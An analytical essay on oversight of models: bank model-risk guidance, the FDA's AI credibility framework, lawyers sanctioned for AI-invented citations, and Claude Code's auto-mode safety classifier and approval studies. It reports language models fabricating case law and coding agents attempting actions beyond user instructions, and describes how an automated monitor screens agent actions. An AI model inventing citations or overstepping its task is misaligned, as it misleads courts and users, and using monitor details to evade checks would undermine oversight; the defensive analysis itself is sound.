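Banks use statistical models to approve loans, detect fraud and calculate how much capital to hold. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced guidance on these models that dated from 2011. The old guidance is called SR 11-7 and the new guidance SR 26-2, after the numbers of the Federal Reserve letters that announced them. The new letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), comes with the guidance itself, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

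The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. Model risk is the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models. The table explains the terms used to judge this risk, with two invented examples.

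| Term | Meaning | Model of mortgage defaults | Model of demand for cash at ATMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Risk from the model's complexity, assumptions, inputs and gaps in its data | High, because it has to assume how house prices and jobs will develop | Low, because it needs few assumptions and has plenty of recent data |
| Exposure | How much the output matters to the bank's business decisions | $40 billion of loans | A few unnecessary cash deliveries |
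| Purpose | What the bank uses the model for, and how important that is | Meeting capital requirements | Planning deliveries |
| Materiality | Exposure and purpose together | High | Low |

If the mortgage model understates losses by 0.1% of the loans' value, the error is $40 million. At a bank with $400 million of mortgages, the same error would be $400,000. Under the guidance, two banks may therefore treat similar models differently.

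If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. A material model needs more rigorous testing, for example on data held back from development, on data from a later period and under different assumptions. To validate it, staff assess whether the design makes sense (conceptual soundness), compare outputs with what happened (outcomes analysis), and keep checking as customers, products and markets change (ongoing monitoring).

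The guidance sets no maximum error rate, minimum number of tests or fixed timetable. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the OCC told small banks in 2025 that the earlier guidance did not require validation every year.

Sound practice also includes "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about the change. An analyst who discovers that the mortgage model's data includes no period with unemployment above 10% may keep quiet if they report to the model's developer, and the head of lending may ignore them if they lack standing. A reviewer of single outputs needs much the same qualities and position, but the analyst has an advantage over most such reviewers because outcomes analysis can show which of the model's past estimates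 were wrong.

### Unvalidated models and adjusted outputs

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. The guidance allows exceptions, for example when the business need is urgent. In these cases, the bank should consider the model's limitations more carefully, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

Limits work even when nobody knows the error rate. Suppose a bank wants a new fraud model to release payments that an older system has held back. If the model may release at most 200 payments a day, each of up to $500, the bank can't lose more than $100,000 a day in released payments, even if every release is a mistake. Monitoring alone would offer less protection, because customers may take weeks to report a fraud.

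When a model stops performing as expected, the bank can rebuild it or correct its outputs with an overlay. An overlay can change thousands of outputs at once, unlike an override, which changes one after someone has looked at the case. Under the guidance, banks can also apply overlays to suppliers' models, whose code and data they may not be able to see, but they should support the overlays with monitoring and outcomes analysis.

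Suppose a model predicted 40 defaults among 2,000 loans and 60 occurred. The bank might multiply the model's future estimates by 1.5. But with so few defaults, the right multiplier could be from about 1.1 to 1.9, and the range would be wider if a local factory closure had caused several defaults at once. Such an overlay improves calibration but not ranking. If the model rates a risky borrower as safer than a reliable one, multiplying both estimates by 1.5 leaves them in the same order.

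The guidance sets no enforceable standards, so a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. Under a footnote, regulators may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an untested model therefore has to show that using it is unsafe or unlawful, which is probably harder before the model has caused a loss.

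### The gap for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider both novel and rapidly changing. It still covers other machine learning. If a bank replaced a statistical credit model with a language model that made the same lending decisions, the stakes would not change, but the guidance would no longer apply. The bank would have to choose its controls under its own risk management policies.

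American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially about agents. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, stresses that banks must still address the risks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged the guidance's narrow scope two weeks after its release. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, she called for an assessment of whether the Federal Reserve's guidance on AI is "fit for the future". Harker (2026) is less worried, and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to ensure AI systems operate safely.

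In April the three regulators promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked for comments on a different subject, its examinations of banks' information technology. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, described regulators questioning banks directly about the limits on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions and how a bank can shut them down.

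The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. (Federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.) The framework suggests rating a system by the potential consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. SR 26-2 would not cover the rules-based agent, since it excludes software that only follows fixed rules.

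The framework outlines four risk tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 4, the lowest risk, is for systems under human control with no exposed customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026).

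The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each output or action before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors that may determine the choice, including the potential consequences, whether the bank can reverse an action, and the volume of work. If an agent made 10,000 payments a day and each took two minutes to approve, the bank would need about 42 full-time staff to approve them all. One person watching a dashboard could stop a run of strange payments but would probably miss a single wrong one. The bank might therefore require approval only for large or irreversible payments.

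National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* explains that the framework also warns against approval in name only, much as the UK's data protection regulator does.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, under the framework, a single round of validation may not be enough because an AI system can produce different outputs each time and its behaviour can change when a supplier updates it or someone alters its instructions. If a bank runs 300 tests without finding an error, the result applies only to the version it tested. Repeating the tests after each monthly update would mean 3,600 tests a year, so the bank needs a quick way to check whether each answer is right.

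The OCC was the first federal bank regulator to release a framework specifically for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The framework creates no new requirements, mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and applies only to banks the OCC supervises. State regulators have their own optional framework, which includes a worksheet for rating individual uses of AI, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*.

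### The FDA's seven steps

Drug companies use AI to analyse trial data, predict how patients will respond and choose manufacturing conditions. The FDA has dealt with more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. In January 2025 it published a draft of *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs, or AI used for office work, such as writing a submission, that doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or study results.

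The aim is to establish a model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its performance for a particular context of use. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering a question. A company goes through seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
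4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk in the third step combines ratings of model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong answer to the question would be, given the severity and probability of the harm. The company rates decision consequence without regard to how it uses the model. The draft works through two hypothetical examples.

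| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Trial of a drug with a life-threatening side effect | Factory filling vials with an injectable drug |
| Question | Which participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| AI's role | Predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values | Checks images of every vial |
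| Other evidence | None | Volume measurements on a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The sample protects patients better against common underfilling of Drug B's vials than against rare underfilling. Suppose staff measure 50 vials per batch. If 5% of the vials in a batch are underfilled, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are, the chance is 40%. A low rating for the AI's influence is still reasonable if the factory would release batches based on the sample alone without the AI, because the AI then only adds a check. The rating would not be reasonable if the factory measured fewer vials because it trusted the AI.

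The fourth step scales the work to the risk. For some low-risk models, the FDA may ask for minimal information. For a high-risk model, it may want details of the design, training data, test data and results, and the model should meet stricter performance criteria. The test data should be independent of the development data, for instance from another trial or health system. Companies should report all performance estimates with confidence intervals. If a person will work with the AI, the company should evaluate the two together rather than the model alone, which most oversight laws do not require.

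The company developing Drug A has unusually good data for such a test because all participants in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours. It therefore knows what happened to the people who would have been sent home under the model, whereas a court doesn't know what the defendants it kept in jail would have done if released.

According to a footnote in the draft, the first three steps (the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk) come from ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging the credibility of computer models of medical devices. The engineers developed it for physics-based models, such as one that uses known equations to calculate the stress on a hip implant. Engineers can check that the software solves the equations correctly and compare the answers with laboratory measurements. Drug A's model has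 no equation for the side effect and learns the pattern from patient data, so its credibility depends much more on whether those patients resemble the ones in the new trial. The FDA could borrow the standard's way of rating risk, but it had to add detailed questions about data and training.

In June 2026 the FDA still listed the guidance as a draft that was "not for implementation". Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing*, the FDA also included the idea of a context of use in another draft in March 2026, on alternatives to animal tests such as organ chips and computer models. The agency warns that accepting a method in one review does not mean approving it in general.

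### When the evidence falls short

Suppose Drug A's developer wants to be 95% sure that no more than one in 1,000 participants sent home will have the side effect. The developer would need about 3,000 past participants whom the model rates as low risk, none of whom had the side effect. With only 300 such participants, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

The draft gives five options for a model whose credibility is too low for its risk. The examples for Drug A are illustrations, because the draft's own examples stop at the third step.

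| Option | Possible use for Drug A |
|---|---|
| Reduce the model's influence by adding other types of evidence | Send participants home only if a separate blood test also shows low risk |
| Test more rigorously or add development data | Include participants from further trials |
| Add controls that reduce the risk | Have participants wear a monitor and stay near a hospital |
| Change the modelling approach | Build a different kind of model |
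| Reject or revise the context of use | Use the model only to decide who needs extra monitoring in hospital |

The first option doesn't require a more accurate model. If the blood test catches 90% of the participants whom the model wrongly rates as low risk, it reduces the upper limit from 1% to 0.1%, which meets the target. This holds only if the test works that well on the people the model misses. The decision consequence would still be high, so, as with Drug B, the best rating the developer could expect is medium.

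Other evidence reduces the model's influence only if it's independent of the model. The AI's conclusion doesn't affect a measurement of a vial's volume. But a doctor who sees the words "low risk" before deciding whether to send someone home may simply agree, so the model's rating might still determine nearly every decision, as SCHUFA's score did at some lenders. The developer could check for this by having doctors assess some participants without seeing the rating.

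### From use to tests, and from tests to use

Both schemes mainly base the amount of testing on the model's planned use. But a bank that limits an unvalidated model, or a drug company that revises its model's context of use, decides what the model may do based on the available evidence.

Suppose a bank will accept an average loss of $2 per payment from an AI agent's errors. If a wrong payment costs $1,000, the error rate must not exceed 0.2%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 tests without an error. If the bank has completed only 300 such tests, the error rate could be as high as 1%, so it can let the agent make payments of up to $200. The bank can raise the limit as it completes more tests without an error.

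An organisation can benefit from a model early by relying on test results to justify its use, but the tests have to represent the narrower use. If the 300 tests were mostly large payments to known suppliers, they provide little evidence about small payments to new recipients. SR 26-2 warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty, and recommends considering further analysis.

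A developer who chooses a model's use after seeing the results can also mistake luck for reliability. Suppose 2% of all participants have Drug A's side effect, and the developer looks for a safe subgroup by checking ten separate groups of 100 people, all with the same underlying risk. Each group has a 13% chance of containing no cases, so the chance that at least one group has none is about 76%. The developer might then propose sending that group home.

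The FDA's sequence offers some protection, because the company defines the question and the use before it tests the model, and must report departures from its plan. But the fifth option lets the company revise the use and repeat the process. To be safe, it should test each revised use on new data, since the old test data have become part of the model's development.

### Coarse ratings

The life-threatening reaction to Drug A and the wrong volume in Drug B's vials both get a "high" rating for decision consequence, although their likely harms are very different. An error that does 100 times as much harm calls for about 100 times as many clean tests, but the shared rating doesn't show that difference.

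Broad categories have caused problems in finance. According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), markets and regulators in the early 2000s for a time treated all AAA-rated securities as equally low in risk, though these included both bonds from solid companies and complex products built from pools of lower-grade debt.

A bank with hundreds of models can't calculate an exact expected loss for each, and invented figures would be worse than categories. It can still record a rough range of possible losses next to each model's rating, so that staff give more attention to a model that could cost the bank $500 million than to one in the same category that could cost it $5 million.

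Rating models one at a time can also hide a shared weakness. If 200 models each put $1 million at risk, a bank might rate every one immaterial. But if they all depend on the same house-price forecast, one mistake in it could cost $200 million. SR 26-2 therefore recommends that banks also assess the models' combined risk, including their reliance on common data and assumptions.

### Organisations that rate themselves

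A bank rates the materiality of its own models, and it saves money by rating a model as immaterial. Its own employees may carry out effective challenge. The guidance mentions conflicts of interest between developers and validators, but it lets each bank choose its own structure and says the rigour of the review matters more.

The FDA has more control, because it can disagree with a company's risk rating and with the company's conclusion that a model is adequate. It strongly encourages companies to discuss the rating and the plan early. But for some uses, such as monitoring the side effects of drugs already on the market, a company may complete all seven steps alone and show the documents only on request, for example during an inspection.

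A bank could check its model ratings by having outside experts re-rate a random sample without seeing the original ratings. Suppose they recheck 30 of 400 low-rated models and find that six should have been rated higher. The true share of underrated models could be from about 8% to 39%. Even at the lower end, around 30 of the 400 models would need more testing.

SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and its examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed decisions. If a model leads a bank to wrongly refuse small loans to many reliable applicants, the errors may cost the bank little, so it could rate the model as low risk even though a refusal may seriously harm an applicant. The bank would still have to obey consumer protection and discrimination laws. The OCC's framework is better on this point because its tiers depend partly on the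 effect on customers.

### High stakes with few outcomes

The models that most need testing often have the fewest outcomes to test them on. A bank's survival in a severe recession may depend on its estimate of its losses. If the bank's model did well in all four past recessions available for testing, it could still fail in up to 53% of recessions, by the formula for error-free tests. Testing the model on thousands of individual loans from each recession does not solve the problem, because the same fall in house prices affected all the loans in that recession.

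SR 26-2 allows validators to rely on other evidence, such as a review of the model's assumptions or a comparison with other models. The comparison is less informative if all the models were trained on data from the same four recessions, just as hurricane models with correlated errors add little information to each other. A review of assumptions can show that a model's training data include no 30% fall in house prices, but it can't show how large the model's error would be in such a fall.

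AI agents present a similar difficulty with rare failures. Suppose an agent makes a $5 million error once in 100,000 payments. The average loss is $50 per payment, far more than the $2 that the bank in the earlier example would accept. Yet 10,000 tests would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the error. Testing more ordinary payments would be an expensive way to find it. The bank would do better to test unusual and hostile inputs and to set a payment limit that the agent cannot change.

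## Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Language models sometimes invent such decisions and give them plausible names and reference numbers. This error is commonly called a hallucination. Anyone with access to a case-law database can check in minutes whether a cited decision exists, whereas a bank may have to wait for a recession to learn whether its loss estimates were right.

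Invented citations became a matter of professional discipline in June 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers had filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT made up. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, the federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that two of the lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court.

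### What the case count shows

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) puts the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

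New cases seem to be getting rarer. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools. At the current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, but that probably exaggerates the decline. Charlotin adds decisions as he learns of them, so the count for the most recent weeks is likely to be incomplete.

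The database can't show how often AI invents citations, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors or went unchallenged. Most entries also don't record a professional sanction against a lawyer. Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill analysed in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers, 116 of whom had a professional sanction recorded. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. That may be true, but the counts alone can't establish it, because there are no figures on how many briefs lawyers wrote with each tool. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name a tool, of which about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

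### Reviews that missed the errors

In several of these cases, somebody had reviewed the document. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, apologised to a court in April 2026 for AI-invented citations in a bankruptcy motion. In its letter, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026), the firm admitted that its staff had not followed its AI policy. Its separate citation review had also missed the invented citations, along with other errors that seemed to have been made by people. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the mistakes.

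A reviewer can read a brief closely and still not check whether the cases exist. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that in December 2025 a court fined an Illinois firm $50,000 and the partner who had used ChatGPT another $10,000. Other partners reviewed her work, as she knew they would, but lead counsel did not consider checking cases part of his final review. He also argued that only one of 58 citations was false. The opposing lawyers then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the brief's claims.

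Other lawyers have left the checking to AI. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft, so the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the cited decisions. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

The consequences were much worse in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in one defence brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He then filed false citations in two more documents. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a trial, and in October she ordered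 him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Repeated AI review does little good if the reviewing model cannot look cases up. Charlotin told AFP, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that citations always have the same format, which makes it easy for an AI to produce convincing fakes.

Courts can make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order from a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and quoted invented legislative text. A law clerk had used AI, and the judge conceded that the draft should never have been issued. In October 2026 an appeals court removed the judge from the case.

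Good opposing lawyers are effective at catching invented citations, as the first two cases show. But people without a lawyer may be unable to check the other side's brief, and a firm cannot count on its opponent to find a mistake before the judge does. The firm would do better to make one named person responsible for opening every cited decision.

### The American Bar Association's sliding scale

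The American Bar Association (ABA), a national organisation of lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. Its ethics opinions are advisory, but state bars often draw on them. According to LawNext, the opinion warns lawyers not to rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. A tool made for legal work, or one used for a limited task such as generating ideas, may need less review, particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with it gives them reasonable grounds to rely on its results.

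The opinion also discusses a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer may not have to read every contract if a trial on some of them shows that the tool summarises them correctly.

The rule is stricter for court filings. Lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations before submitting anything, and correct any errors, including a failure to mention a controlling decision. They may charge clients for the time this takes.

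National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (4 May 2026) objects to the allowance for experience, which Mississippi's bar had copied word for word. It argues that a lawyer's experience is a weak reason to reduce review, because suppliers keep changing their models, interfaces and safeguards. The ABA itself calls these tools a "rapidly moving target". The article also rejects Mississippi's advice to "trust but verify", saying that a lawyer should treat an output as unverified until someone has confirmed it.

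Personal experience is also a small sample. If a lawyer has looked up 50 citations from a tool and found them all genuine, the tool's true rate of invented citations could still be as high as 5.8%, by the formula for error-free tests. A lawyer who has rarely looked up a citation has very few test results, even if they have never seen the tool invent a case.

The article also cites a Stanford study, mentioned in the ABA's opinion, in which leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. These figures are out of date. The ABA cited them in July 2024, so the tests are more than two years old, and AI models have improved greatly since then. The study also counted as hallucinations answers that misstated the law or cited a real case that did not support them, so the range is not a rate of invented citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still presented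 the range in June 2026 as the current hallucination rate of such tools.

Newer evidence shows that legal research tools still fail, but not how often. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists two sanctions from 28 April 2026 alone in cases where lawyers had used CoCounsel and Lexis+ Protégé, which are made for the profession. Earlier that month, a federal appeals court warned in *United States v. Farris* that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". A lawyer choosing a tool needs a current test of that product on questions like their own, with separate rates for invented cases, false quotations and misstated law.

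In defence of the ABA, checking everything to the same standard would be expensive, and some tasks carry little risk. A lawyer who asks for ten possible arguments and discards eight would waste time by verifying all ten. The article partly accepts this, since it calls for lawyers to verify outputs "according to risk". The remaining disagreement is whether a tool's record should also reduce review. Under the review formula it should, but only if the lawyer knows the error rate, because review prevents less loss when errors are rarer.

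The objection is also less damaging for court filings than the article suggests. It concerns a lawyer who reviews a familiar tool's output less carefully and files fake cases, but the opinion's stricter rule already requires that lawyer to check the citations. The allowance for experience matters more for advice to clients and other work that no judge or opponent will examine.

### Small error rates across many citations

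A tool that is right about almost every citation can still produce many faulty briefs. If the tool invents a share p of its citations and the errors are independent, the chance that a brief with n citations contains at least one invented citation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to a firm that files 200 briefs a year with 30 citations each.

| Invented citations | Chance of at least one in a brief | Briefs affected per year |
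|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 157 |
| 1% | 26% | 52 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6 |

Real errors probably cluster, as they did in the *Flycatcher* brief. If invented citations always came in groups of five, an average rate of 1% would affect only about 6% of briefs, but five invented citations in one brief would be much harder to explain to a judge than one.

If looking up a citation takes two minutes and a lawyer's time costs $400 an hour, checking a brief with 30 citations costs $400. If 1% of citations are invented, the firm spends about $1,500 for each brief it finds with an invented citation. At 0.1%, it spends about $13,500, which might look excessive because Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 in the US lawyers' cases with a recorded payment above one dollar.

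However, that payment can be a small part of the harm. The client in *Flycatcher* lost the whole case, and a false citation also wastes the opponent's and the court's time. The lookup adds little work, because lawyers already have to read the decisions they cite. The judge in *Flycatcher* held that the lawyer would have broken the rules "by submitting cases without reading them" even if his explanation was true. A low error rate therefore doesn't excuse skipping the lookup. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker that can help with this step.

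Finding that a case exists is only the first check. The table shows what it takes to find other kinds of error.

| Error | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Invented case | Search for it in a case-law database |
| False quotation | Search the text of the decision |
| Real case that doesn't support the claim | Read the relevant part of the decision |
| Clause missing from a contract summary | Read the contract |

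Unlike the first three errors, a missing clause leaves nothing on the page for a reviewer to check. For example, lawyers for a company that wants to buy a competitor might use AI to summarise the competitor's 500 customer contracts. One summary might omit a clause that lets the largest customer leave if the business is sold. Every sentence in that summary could still be accurate, so nothing in it would prompt a lawyer to open the contract.

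The ABA's suggestion to test a subset first is better than relying on experience, because the tool is tested on the documents in question. But a subset has to be large to rule out rare omissions. If the lawyers check 50 contracts chosen at random and find no omissions, up to 5.8% of the summaries could still have them, or about 26 of the other 450. To be 95% sure that fewer than five of the 500 summaries have omissions, they would have to check about 225 without finding any.

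Fifty checks may be enough if the company only wants a rough idea of when the contracts expire, but they are not enough if one missed clause could cost it millions. In that case, the lawyers could read the most valuable contracts in full and use an ordinary text search to look for change-of-ownership terms in the rest. The National Law Review article similarly criticizes the ABA's example for not mentioning the stakes or whether the subset is representative. It adds that the model, the software that reads the documents or a supplier's setting may change between the test and the review. The lawyers should therefore run both on the same version.

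### AI output as evidence in court

Jurors cannot check a face recognition match the way a judge can look up a citation. The committee that drafts changes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence has considered requiring proof that the system producing such evidence is reliable. Rule 702 already requires an expert witness's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to AI output that a party presents without an expert, for instance through an employee who ran a face search but does not know how the software works.

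Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft from May that would normally require a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as "convincing validation tests" and objective studies showing a low error rate. Under the draft's explanatory note, courts should consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether the system was validated in similar enough circumstances, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually reject the evidence, although an expert may overcome this with validation studies.

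The warnings in the Loomis case left out facts like these. However, the draft doesn't define a low error rate, and whether a rate is low depends on how many comparisons the system makes. If face recognition software wrongly matches one pair of photographs in 100,000, a search through a million photographs will return about ten innocent people. A validation study that compared only single pairs would make evidence from such a search seem far stronger than it is.

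The proposal has stalled. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment. Some critics feared that it would cover routine evidence such as location data, and others feared that the cost of technical experts would disadvantage poorer litigants. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided to study its new draft further instead of recommending it, and in June its parent committee agreed.

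Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at a hearing on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the output of ordinary software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Even if officials revive Rule 707, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that it could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026. Until then, a party who presents AI output without an expert may avoid the reliability test that an expert would face.

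## Coding agents and approval prompts

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks on a user's computer. If a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, changes the code, runs a command to test the change, and tries again if the test fails. Unlike a lawyer, who can look up every citation before a brief reaches the court, someone who supervises a coding agent may have to make dozens of decisions a day, each within seconds.

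Commands make an agent useful, but they take effect immediately. A command can delete files, send private data to another company or change a live database, and the finished code may show no trace of it. Many agents therefore ask for permission before running a command. This is full review, since the user sees each command in advance and can refuse it.

### From approval to an automated check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an alternative on 24 March, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. After a trial with team customers, the company opened auto mode to everyone on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent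 versions start in auto mode on every plan, except at organisations that use the settings for US health privacy law.

Anthropic's main reason for making auto mode the default in Claude Code was approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all the commands may have been safe. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, so for many users the realistic alternative to an automated check was no check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved all actions in advance in 80 of these cases, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making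 clear what it would do to the files.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the automated check. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and the user can inspect the edits through version control, which records earlier versions of the code. The second model checks most other actions. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block, leaning towards blocking, and reasons through the case only if that decision is to block. In a test on 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, the quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%.

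The check looks for actions that destroy something irreversibly, send data outside the systems the user trusts, weaken security or go beyond what the user asked for. In one incident from the company's log, a user told the agent to cancel "my job". The agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Auto mode would block that deletion. By default, it also blocks changes to production (the live system customers use) and merging code that no person has approved.

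The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. When the company's engineers also gave it the explanations and the results of earlier actions, it did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the user's instructions.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return until the user approves an action. Users can also choose commands that always need their approval, such as those that publish code to a shared repository, according to Anthropic's configuration guide.

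### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the automated check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They did coding work in a test environment and knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it. The table compares the testers' answers with the check's decisions on the same commands.

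| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They refused six, which suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to catch.

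If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, then at the study's rates a person who reviews every command in addition to the check would answer about 175,000 prompts for each additional dangerous command stopped. At three seconds per prompt, that takes about 146 hours. The review is worthwhile only if the damage from an average dangerous command exceeds the value of those hours, which is plausible for a hospital's live database but not for a hobby project.

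The figure of 943 also applies only if the person and the check can each stop a command. If the check had left the final decision on the 937 commands it blocked to the testers, and they had given the same answers, 800 of those commands would have run. A warning on the prompt might have made the testers more careful, but the study did not test one.

The same difficulty appeared in an experiment with a simulated personal assistant. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. In one group, a model referred all seven to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. Participants saw a neutral description of each action and were not told that the model had flagged it as doubtful.

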